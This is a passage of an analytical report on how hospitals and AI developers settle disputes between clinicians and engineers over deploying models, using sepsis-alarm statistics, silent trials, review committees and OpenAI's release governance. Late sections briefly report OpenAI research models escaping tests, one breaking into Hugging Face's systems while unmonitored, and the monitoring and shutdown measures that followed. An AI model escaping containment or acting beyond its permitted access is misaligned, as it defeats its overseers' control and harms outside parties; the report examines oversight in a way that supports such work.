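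The form also settled the question that had divided the psychiatrists by classing a failure to remind users that they were talking to an AI as less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians who follow that instruction will agree more often, but somebody had to choose it. When the instructions leave such a choice open, training may not be enough to produce agreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians rated chatbot conversations with simulated teenagers after two training sessions and still found it hard to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

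### Errors of fact and differences of value

When an expert calls a model unsafe, the expert may be making a factual prediction, expressing a view about which harms matter most, or both. Patient data can show whether asthmatic patients are more likely to die if a hospital sends them home, but it can't settle how many unnecessary admissions the hospital should accept to prevent one death. So the clinicians who chose such different thresholds for ovarian tumours might still have agreed about every patient's risk.

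Jafari and colleagues conclude that their psychiatrists held different professional values that better measurement could not reconcile. That is probably true of part of the disagreement, but one psychiatrist marked down cold, generic answers because they might make a person close the chat and not try again. Researchers could test that prediction by counting how many people continue the conversation or seek help. If it were wrong, the psychiatrist might well change the ratings.

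Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want the pneumonia model to rate asthmatic patients as low-risk, because they are low-risk under normal care. The same prediction is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. An engineer who calls the prediction accurate and a doctor who calls it unsafe can both be right, and they can settle the disagreement by agreeing on what the model is for.

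Asking each side what result would change its mind can help separate facts from values. Better records could have shown how often robotaxis in San Francisco delayed emergency crews, but not how many delays were worth accepting to prevent one injury. Technical teams can hide such a value judgment in a threshold, and domain reviewers can hide one by presenting their own risk tolerance as a professional finding.

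### Which warnings people remember

The comparison of the eight cases has a serious weakness, because correct warnings are more likely to be recorded than mistaken ones. A warning that comes true makes news, leads to investigations and ends up in papers about AI safety. If an expert's mistaken objection keeps a useful model out of a hospital, the patients it would have helped never find out.

Experts can look far more reliable than they are if their correct warnings become better known than their mistaken ones. Suppose experts object to 100 models and are right about 20. If half of the correct warnings become well known but only 5% of the mistaken ones do, people will remember ten correct warnings and four mistaken ones. The experts will seem to have been right 71% of the time, when they were right 20% of the time.

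The pneumonia project may have led to hidden errors of this kind. The researchers chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network. Logistic regression probably misjudged some patients whom the network would have classified correctly, but nobody can identify them. The loss of accuracy may have been small, since the gap in AUROC on the second set of patients was only about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues still had good reasons for the choice, but the story is memorable because of the danger they avoided.

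Technical teams' successes are also hard to see, because when an engineer finds and fixes a fault before release, there is usually no dispute to write about. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was unusual in becoming public. There is also no dispute when both groups approve a tool that doesn't work. For example, radiologists' professional judgment did not keep computer-aided detection out of clinics.

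Research on statistical rules is the closest thing to a record of experts' mistaken objections. Grove and Meehl complained that most professionals still relied on their own judgment after 66 years of evidence that simple rules did at least as well. Those professionals presumably made many worse predictions as a result, few of which would have been reported in the news.

This selection problem weakens any claim about how often domain reviewers are right, but it matters much less for the claim about what kinds of error they notice. Jabbour's team assigned clinicians at random, and Grove and colleagues searched widely for studies regardless of which side had won, so neither result depends on famous warnings. The evidence on what experts catch is more selective. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study Allegheny County only because it disclosed its software fault, which they say organisations rarely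 do, and the asthma story became well known because it was so striking. Both cases still show how knowledge of the work can expose a mistake that a good test score hides. To estimate how often such objections are correct, an institution would have to record every objection its staff made before a launch, including those it overruled, and later check what happened.

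## Tests that can settle a disagreement

A nurse who calls a sepsis alarm unsafe and an engineer who calls it safe may agree about how often it is right. They may differ only in how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case. Net benefit brings that difference into the open, because each of them has to name a number, p, which is the risk of sepsis at which they would want an alert. The formula is

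net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

where TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients. Someone who wants an alert at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each true one, so the formula charges a ninth of a true alarm for every false one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a wine importer who converts costs in euros into dollars before working out the profit. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding seven cases in every 100 patients with no false alarms at all.

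A model also has to beat two strategies that need no model, which are to check every patient and to check nobody.

### Three verdicts on one alarm

In the 2021 Michigan evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model, 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model caught 22 of the 66 and raised 159 false alarms. Having clinicians assess everyone would catch all 66, but 934 of the assessments would be unnecessary. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 hospitalisations for three imaginary reviewers.

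| Wants an alert at a risk of | False alarms accepted per true one | Follow the model | Check everyone | No alerts | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 0 | Check everyone |
| 10% | 9 | 4.3 | −37.8 | 0 | Follow the model |
| 20% | 4 | −17.8 | −167.5 | 0 | No alerts |

All three accept the same facts, and none of them has made a mistake. The model is the best choice only for reviewers whose p lies between about 5.4% and 12%. Those limits are the sepsis rates among unflagged patients (44 of 819) and flagged patients, respectively. A reviewer who wants an alert at a 4% risk would want one for the unflagged patients too, and a reviewer who wants one only at 20% would not want alerts for patients with a 12% risk.

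The limits apply to Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6. A higher threshold would flag fewer and sicker patients, which would probably raise both limits. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic considered a higher threshold suitable for attending physicians and nurses, so the company also thought the right setting depends on who receives the alert.

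The verdict depends just as much on which correct alerts count as catches. Only 183 of them concerned patients whom doctors had not treated in time, and staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to reach each one. If only those patients count, the upper limit drops from 12% to 2.6% and the lower limit is about 2.2%, so the model is the best choice for almost nobody. The reviewer who wants an alert at 10% would accept the model under the broader count and reject it under the narrower one, while weighing errors the same way. The narrower count is harsh, though, because the MetroHealth trial found that alerts can speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis.

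Epic's second model does better. Given the sensitivity and specificity that Wong and colleagues measured, it is the best choice for any p between about 2% and 13% at Michigan, and between about 3% and 26% in Oregon. The reviewer at 10% would want it in both places, and the reviewer at 20% would want it only in Oregon.

Vickers and colleagues recommend first agreeing on a reasonable range for the threshold p and then checking whether the model is best across all of it. If it is best across only part of the range, they would usually call its benefit unproven. Epic's first model fails that test if 4% and 20% are both reasonable thresholds. Vickers and colleagues also warn against the common mistake of finding the range where a model does well and then telling doctors to use a threshold in that range.

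### What the formula leaves out

Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight, so the fortieth in a shift counts no more than the first. But staff tire of false alarms and may ignore the next true one. The Michigan researchers warned of this alert fatigue, according to Healthcare Innovation, but in their figures they counted a patient as caught whether or not anyone would have responded to the alert.

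Staff may also be too busy to act on every alert. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) shows how to adjust for this, using a hypothetical model that recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. If Michigan's staff could have acted on only half of the alerts, and picked them without regard to risk, the benefit for the reviewer at 10% would have fallen from 4.3 to about 2.2. A hospital can do this calculation before anyone sees the model's output.

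The threshold p already accounts for how well the treatment works, so the formula has no separate term for it. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at exactly 10% it would prevent heart attacks in 1% of patients, as many as it would harm. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Two doctors may therefore choose different thresholds because they disagree about how well early antibiotics work, which research can help to answer. Asking reviewers why they chose their number helps to rule this out before concluding that they have different values.

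### Agreeing on the terms first

The same data can often make a model look good on one measure and bad on another, as Tuttle and colleagues found when they scored Epic's second model by patient and then by prediction. Anyone who chooses the measure after seeing both results can defend whatever they already believed. Epic objected to Michigan's definition of sepsis and its alert threshold after the results were public. If Epic and Michigan had agreed on both beforehand, they would have had much less to argue about.

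Before seeing any data, the two sides should write down the label, the threshold and the result that would change their minds. For a sepsis alarm, a nurse and an engineer might agree that two doctors who have not seen the model's scores will decide who had sepsis, and that any threshold p from 5% to 10% is reasonable. The model is the best choice across that range if more than 10% of flagged patients and fewer than 5% of unflagged patients have sepsis. The engineer promises to withdraw the model if it fails either condition, and the nurse promises to drop the objection about false alarms if it meets both. If they can't agree on a range for p, they at least know that another accuracy test won't settle their disagreement.

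Some researchers already fix part of this in advance. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* tests a model that selects breast cell samples for a second look. The paper plots net benefit for thresholds from 5% to 95% but limits its conclusions in advance to thresholds between 5% and 30%.

Badly chosen criteria can still mislead. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) set eight criteria before testing five models that detect chronic kidney disease. All five had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on patients from the original dataset. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, the AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and no model scored more than 4 points out of 16. The test was very hard because the Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in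 with typical values from the original data.

Every model got two of its points automatically because the code was public. Four models earned another two for giving a single definite answer for at least 70% of patients, even though their answers included the truth for fewer than a quarter of patients. A doctor who read the list beforehand might have objected to rewarding confident wrong answers.

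### Five tests, from cheapest to dearest

Tests can help with three of the five sources of disagreement. No test can settle the other two, how to weigh one error against another and how much evidence is enough, so the two sides have to address those in their agreement.

| Test | Is the label right? | Does the model work on these patients? | How will staff respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint review of cases | Often | Only a rough idea | No |
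| Subgroup tests | No | Yes, for the groups tested | No |
| Silent trial | Only if experts check the cases | Yes, at that hospital | No |
| Staged rollout | Only if experts check the cases | Yes, at the sites included | Partly |
| Randomised trial | Less important if the trial measures patients' health | Yes, for patients like those enrolled | Yes, in the trial's conditions |

A domain reviewer and an engineer can start with a joint review of the same patients' files, which takes a few days at most. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which language models extracted quality measures from hospital records. Human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between the models and the staff who normally did this work. A hospital that treated its staff's answers as correct would have counted every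 disagreement as a model error.

The reviewers should also read some files on which the model and the staff agreed, because both may have missed the same thing. Among 100 randomly chosen patients whom Epic's first model did not flag at Michigan, about five would have had sepsis. Five cases would be enough to show that the model misses some patients but too few to estimate how many. Reading more files won't help if experts interpret the same file differently, as doctors did with the asthma case used to test ChatGPT Health.

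**Subgroup tests.** Splitting existing results by type of patient takes little extra work. Wong and colleagues compared the second Epic model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it was closely related to how common sepsis was in each group. They did not sort patients by diagnosis, so their comparison can't settle the oncology nurse Melissa Beebe's complaint that a sepsis alert had ignored a patient's leukaemia. Her complaint is worth testing separately, since the University of Michigan reported that Epic's first model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients.

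Whoever raises an objection should name the patient group it concerns before the test, because anyone who checks enough groups will find one with poor results by chance. The group also has to be large, because estimating sensitivity to within ten percentage points takes about 100 sepsis cases, or roughly 2,500 patients if 4% of them develop sepsis. As with the chest X-rays, the test needs labels that don't repeat doctors' mistakes.

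**Silent trial.** *The silent trial*, a paper on obstructed kidneys in infants, showed how a model's performance can collapse on live data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a more recent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. Over six months in 2024, a model predicted how long each child would stay for 1,052 admissions to heart services. Clinicians never saw the predictions, so they could not become self-fulfilling.

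Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second model in the same way. A hospital can use such a trial to estimate how many alerts its staff would get and to calculate net benefit for its own patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) warns that there are no formal guidelines for silent trials, though a project called CANAIRI is preparing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, but a trial that reported only AUROC would not address a nurse's concern about workload.

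In a **staged rollout**, a hospital introduces a model on a few wards and expands only if the results are good enough. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a 2026 article on AI in reproductive health, proposes a silent phase, then a small pilot that records why staff override the model, then a study with a comparison group. The hospital would suspend the model if an essential input was missing or performance moved outside preset limits.

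A stopping rule needs enough cases to be reliable. Suppose a hospital decides to stop using a model if fewer than 10% of its alerts are real. In this example, a good model's alerts are real 20% of the time and a bad model's 5% of the time. If the hospital checks after 20 alerts, it has a 7% chance of stopping a good model and a 26% chance of keeping a bad one. After 100 alerts, those chances fall to about 0.2% and 3%. Waiting that long would be wrong when the harm is severe, because a single case may justify a pause.

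The rule could also switch off a useful model, because an alert that prompts successful treatment can look false afterwards. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that measured performance can fall for this reason, or because staff or patients have changed, even if the model is as good as ever. A hospital could reduce the problem by silencing the alerts for a small random group of patients and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

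Hospitals sometimes switch models off. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* (Sendak, Balu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a review process at the University of Wisconsin that had overseen the introduction of ten models, the withdrawal of two and one decision not to proceed.

A pilot can't settle a dispute unless both sides accept the same stopping rule. Utah is the first US state to let an AI chatbot, made by Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor. State officials waived the laws that would have prevented this, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). By July, the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). By October, pilots involved four companies, and two health systems had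 signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). More pilots will produce more data, but the board and the state may still interpret it differently.

Only a randomised trial can reliably show whether patients do better with a model than without it, because chance alone decides each patient's group. It also avoids much of the argument about labels. MetroHealth could count days spent alive and out of hospital without deciding exactly when each patient's sepsis began, and the MASAI breast-screening trial could count cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram. But a trial's result may not apply to a hospital with different patients or fewer staff.

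### Trials are slow and models change

The strongest practical objection to randomised trials is that the model may be obsolete before the results arrive. The MASAI trial began recruiting in 2021 and reported its interval-cancer results in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Developers rarely run trials anyway. HealthDay reports that only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised were linked to a registered prospective trial.

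Some trials are much faster. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes one at two emergency departments in San Diego that took less than seven months. The researchers randomly assigned 66 doctors to receive feedback on their sepsis care from a language model or to continue as usual. The trial was quick partly because its main outcome was whether doctors followed Medicare's sepsis rules, and detecting a change in that takes far fewer patients than detecting a change in deaths. It recorded deaths as a secondary outcome.

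Poursoltan and colleagues suggest other comparisons for hospitals that can't randomise. If wards start using a model at different times, the hospital can compare those that have it with those still waiting. It can also compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Patients who score 5 and 6 are about equally ill, but only those who score 6 trigger an alert, so a clear difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. Hospitals learn little from that comparison about patients with very high scores, who may matter most.

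Researchers can also estimate a model's effect before any patient is exposed to it. *AI as an intervention* recommends using past records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the model's advice. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reviews computer simulations of patients moving through care. Both methods can help reject a bad model with little effort, but they are weak grounds for approving one. Past records can mislead, as the pneumonia data did about asthma, and a simulation's results depend on what its designers assume about staff.

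When a model changes after a trial, the hospital does not always have to repeat the whole trial. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says that a change to the model, its instructions or its permissions should prompt a laboratory to consider revalidating it. A hospital might rely on the original trial for evidence about the procedure and run a short silent trial of each new version. This is reasonable if the new version produces about as many alerts as the old one, for the same kinds of patient. If it produces twice as many, staff may respond to them differently, and the original trial is a poor guide to the new version.

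### Silent trials say nothing about staff

A silent trial can predict how many alerts nurses will get but not whether they will answer them. Teams usually follow it with a small pilot to find out. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends testing before the pilot whether users understand the system, trust it too readily or tire of its alerts. During the pilot, a person would have to approve the system's actions, and the laboratory would have a tested way to work without it.

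Even then, a hospital can misread what staff do. If doctors hardly ever edit the letters a model drafts, the letters may be good or the doctors may have stopped reading them carefully. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend using interviews and direct observation alongside the computer's records. The hospital could also have a second doctor, who doesn't know what the first one changed, check a random sample of the approved letters to see how many mistakes the first one missed.

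## Who should have the final say

After a silent trial and a pilot, a nurse and an engineer may still interpret the results differently, and someone has to decide whether to deploy the model. A hospital could leave that decision to its domain reviewers or to its technical team. It could also let either group block deployment, block it only if both groups object, or send disagreements to an independent body.

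The best rule depends on how often each group is wrong and which mistakes do more harm. Nobody has measured these error rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose each group misses 30% of unsafe models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If either group can stop a model, both will miss an unsafe one 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But both will approve a safe model only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so this rule wrongly blocks 19% of safe models.

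If both groups must object to block a model, the hospital stops 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of unsafe models but blocks only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe ones. The table adds an independent body that decides only when the two groups disagree and has the same error rates as they do. The last two columns assume that 20 of every 100 proposed models are unsafe.

| Rule | Unsafe models missed | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models released, per 100 proposed | Safe models blocked, per 100 proposed |
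|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group decides | 30% | 10% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Either can stop | 9% | 19% | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| Both must object | 51% | 1% | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Independent body settles disagreements | 21.6% | 2.8% | 4.3 | 2.2 |

The independent body releases fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than a single group does. Letting either group block a model is best if releasing an unsafe model is more than about five times as harmful as blocking a safe one. Requiring both groups to object before a model is blocked is best only if blocking a safe model is at least four times as harmful as releasing an unsafe one. If only five of the 100 models were unsafe, the first threshold would rise from about five to about 24, because there would be more safe models to block by mistake.

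Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of a second group. Suppose 15% of unsafe models have a fault that neither group can see, and the groups' other misses are independent. Each group still misses 30% overall, but together they now miss about 18% instead of 9%. If they missed exactly the same models, the second group would catch nothing new and would only add mistaken objections. A nurse and an engineer probably share fewer blind spots than two engineers do, so it makes sense to include both. But radiologists and engineers both accepted computer-aided detection for mammograms, which turned out not to help.

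Letting either group block a release makes sense when the model could cause severe or permanent harm, especially if a working alternative exists, as it did when testers felt uneasy about OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Blocking a release only if both groups object makes sense for changes that are easy to reverse, such as new wording in a tool that drafts appointment letters. One group can reasonably decide alone if the other has little to add. Nurses, for example, know better than engineers how many alerts they can answer in a shift. If an independent body decides, it also needs suitable rules. California's utilities commission approved the robotaxis' expansion under rules that required no particular safety record.

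### Hospital committees

University of Wisconsin Health began with a separate working group for each model and later put a permanent committee over them. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes this committee, whose members are clinicians, data scientists, IT staff and ethics specialists, including a law professor. Whoever wants to use a model fills in the first part of a form. The committee then appoints a sub-committee for that model, which must complete the rest of the form before the model can be approved.

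The committee's principles require that the model be tested on the health system's own live data and that clinicians review the label. Reviewers also look at how many alarms the model produces, its sensitivity, and its positive predictive value. The committee can block a model by withholding approval, and it reports to the health system's clinical and informatics leaders. Liao and colleagues describe no procedure for appealing its decisions.

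The health system had withdrawn two models by 2022, neither because of a safety failure. One predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor, and it became unnecessary once the hospital increased its daily staffing. The committee had refused only one model by 2022, which could mean that the sub-committees fixed most problems early or that the committee rarely says no.

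Some tools also go unreviewed. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI built into a larger product, and that it does not necessarily review an FDA-approved device that the hospital can't modify, such as software that screens for diabetic retinopathy. In Thailand, dim rooms and referral rules caused problems for such software, and a hospital that relied on the regulator's approval could overlook conditions like these.

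*AI Safety in Health Systems*, by Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), recommends that each tool have one team to introduce it and another to oversee it, with no members in common if possible. It also recommends that the hospital name the person accountable for final safety decisions and prepare to pause the tool and work without it. The paper draws partly on 2025 guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Under that guidance, near misses count as safety events, so a nurse who stops a bad recommendation before it hurts anyone can still report it.

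At Duke Health, staff can flag AI involvement when they report a safety event. A clinical reviewer from the AI governance programme and the people responsible for the tool then join the investigation. Serious events go to the programme's leaders. Duke also logs complaints that are not safety events, such as a tool that fits badly into the working day. It could log objections raised before each launch the same way.

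The evidence that such committees make patients safer is thin. *Clinically Aligned AI Governance* (Divakaran, 2026) cites institutions that reported clearer accountability and earlier detection of risks after setting up committees, but these are the institutions' own reports. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works in Duke Health's AI governance programme, say that there are no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use AI.

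### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money the bank might lose, and large banks have separate staff to check those models. Regulators call good checking "effective challenge". Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued with two other regulators in April 2026, the people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

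Those conditions are also useful outside banking. A ward nurse who objects to a sepsis alarm has expertise in the work and is independent of the vendor, but usually lacks the standing to change anything. The vendor's chief engineer has expertise and standing but isn't independent.

Bank regulators let each bank decide who has the final say when a model's validators and the business disagree, and who hears an appeal. Banks normally validate a model before using it. If the need is urgent, they can start earlier, provided they tell the people affected about the model's limits and add controls, such as restricting its use. Banks keep an inventory of models and can use their documentation to track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Internal auditors generally check whether the whole process works but do not repeat the validation.

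The 2026 guidance is not binding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, tells banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that supervisors will not criticise them for failing to follow the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance replaces a 2011 version and excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the regulators plan to ask for information about both. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many of the problems with AI themselves.

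Separate reviewers can still approve a flawed model. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring risk for a trading unit that went on to lose about $6 billion. The new model roughly halved the measured risk, partly because of a spreadsheet error. The bank's own inquiry found that the reviewers had been too lenient, and that people in the trading unit had pressed them to finish quickly. The reviewers were formally independent, but they apparently lacked the standing to make the traders wait.

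### Formal dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

NASA strengthened its procedures for dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew. Managers had not pursued engineers' requests for images of the shuttle's damaged wing. Under the current rules, people who disagree with a decision can say they disagree but accept it, or they can file a formal dissent. If time permits, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They take this document to the next level of management, and the dissenter can keep appealing as far as the head of the agency. Engineering and safety staff also have their own chain of command, so a project manager can't simply overrule them.

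In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two officials recorded their objections but did not take the matter further, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

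Discovery returned safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right. If the chance of disaster had been one in 50, which most people would consider far too high, the flight would still have succeeded 98% of the time. The procedure at least ensured that the person who took the risk knew who objected and why.

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a "differing professional opinion" against an agency decision. A three-person panel, with one member chosen from a list the employee supplies, reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official and can ask the agency to publish the file. An employee can't block a decision this way, but managers have to answer the objection in writing.

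It is hard to tell how well either procedure works. If a manager changes a decision as soon as an engineer objects, nobody files a formal dissent, so the recorded cases are mostly ones that informal discussion failed to resolve. People who fear for their careers may also not file.

### OpenAI's release reviews

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say over its releases. The company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers models that might enable severe harm, such as a biological attack. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board of directors can reverse a decision.

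OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary and report suspected violations. The group may consult outside experts but does not have to. By the banks' standard, it has expertise but limited independence, because the people it advises appoint its members.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, adds a firmer rule that it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds the level it has itself set as acceptable. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model. A psychiatrist who thought a model was bad for lonely users would probably have to rely on the separate promise about models' personalities that OpenAI made after the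 GPT-4o update.

In November 2026 OpenAI set out three stages for its most advanced models: research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the board oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and if staff disagree, the advisory group decides. This gives the group the power to decide, but only about disclosure.

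These rules may soon change. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

OpenAI also wants a structured safety document before any large reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls that an "aspirational north star", and the company was still writing the framework. A safety case can help settle a dispute only if someone other than its author has the power to reject it.

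OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will evaluate the company's models and safeguards. This should make the reviews more independent, but all four specialise in testing or interpreting AI, so they may share some of OpenAI's blind spots about how a model affects patients, lawyers or lonely teenagers.

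The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's process can stop a release. The process worked less well in July 2026, when a research model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A review can't help if the people who decide which models need one underestimate a model just as its builders did.

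Stopping a model requires someone to decide to stop it, as well as a way to do it. On 20 September, another research model reached the internet through a gap in its isolation. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this helps only if the person who spots the problem can give that order or quickly reach someone who can.

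### What the law requires

How American law treats medical software depends mostly on whether it counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works from ordinary medical information, it gives recommendations to a health professional, and it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. The last condition addresses nearly the same problem that the oncology nurse Melissa Beebe raised when she complained that a sepsis alert came without an explanation.

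The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026, particularly for software that offers a single recommendation. But that spring it still reviewed Bayesian Health's sepsis tool as a device. Other tools face little or no federal oversight. Joyce and colleagues describe the rules as fragmented among several agencies, with many administrative and documentation tools outside the FDA's authority. They also note that states are passing their own laws. No federal law gives doctors or nurses a vote on whether their hospital should use a model.

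The European Union's AI Act classes most medical AI as "high-risk", as Divakaran explains, and so requires risk management and human oversight. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

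These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. On either timetable, hospitals do not yet have these duties for such devices. When they do, the law will give the overseers power over a system in use, but leave the hospital to decide who chooses it.

### Overriding an alert, and who is liable

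A nurse who overrides an alert may protect one patient, but the model will score the next patient the same way. Hospitals therefore need to consider overrides when they make decisions about the model. For example, they could require a review whenever staff override more than half of a tool's alerts in a month. They would also need to check a sample of the alerts that staff followed, since automation bias may keep staff from overriding bad ones.

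Staff also need to know that the hospital won't punish them for a reasonable override, which Beebe doubted at UC Davis. A hospital could easily promise this in writing, but a court or licensing board could still find that a nurse's override was careless.

Malpractice law generally assumes that clinicians exercise independent judgment, although a model may have shaped that judgment and a vendor or hospital may have caused the error. Divakaran argues that this blurs responsibility and makes it harder to learn from mistakes. It also seems unfair to hold doctors responsible for using a model if they had no say in adopting it. That is a good reason to consult them, though fear of being sued may distort their advice. It can lead a doctor to follow a model as easily as to oppose it, as the Duke doctors' worries about Sepsis Watch suggest.

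Developers in Europe will soon carry more of the risk. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective program will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. Joyce and colleagues suggest that American lawmakers protect hospitals that share reports of AI safety problems, because hospitals may otherwise withhold reports that could be used against them.

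### The case against vetoes

The most serious argument against a veto is that delay can kill people too. Suppose a sound tool would prevent two deaths a year at a hospital, and a reviewer's mistaken objection delays it by six months. One patient dies as a result, and the reviewer is unlikely to hear about it. If the hospital instead releases a dangerous tool and a patient dies, an inquiry may name the people involved. Reviewers with a veto therefore have a personal reason to use it too often.

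Professional self-interest could add to the problem. Radiologists might lose work to software that reads mammograms on its own, and a nurses' union may hope to trade its approval for better staffing. Vendors and hospital managers have interests too. Such interests do not make an objection wrong, but they are a reason to make everyone disclose what they stand to gain and to have someone without a stake settle the dispute.

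A second veto can also make both groups less careful. Engineers may test less thoroughly if a clinical committee will check the model anyway, and the committee may assume the engineers have done the testing. If each group's miss rate rose from 30% to 50%, the two together would miss 25% of unsafe models. That is only slightly better than the 30% that one careful group would miss, and the hospital would still wrongly block 19% of safe models. Keeping a record of what each group approved, and what later went wrong, would give both a reason to stay careful.

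Advisers without a veto avoid some of these problems because they can object without delaying a useful tool, and one person remains clearly responsible. But that person can ignore them, as OpenAI at first did when its well-being council unanimously opposed an adult mode. Requiring a written answer to each objection, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, makes advice harder to ignore without turning it into a veto.

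A hospital could also let either group pause a launch but not cancel it. The objecting group would have, say, two weeks to write down its reasons and name a result that would change its mind. Someone outside both groups would then decide. A mistaken two-week pause does much less harm than a mistaken cancellation, so this can be a good rule even if most proposed models are safe. The risk of severe harm may justify a longer pause, and a group that keeps pausing safe models should have to explain why.

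The hospital must also decide in advance what happens if nobody has made a decision by the deadline. For a new model, the safer default is usually to delay deployment, because patients still get the care they had before. If staff already depend on a model, switching it off can be dangerous, so the hospital should first make sure they can work without it.
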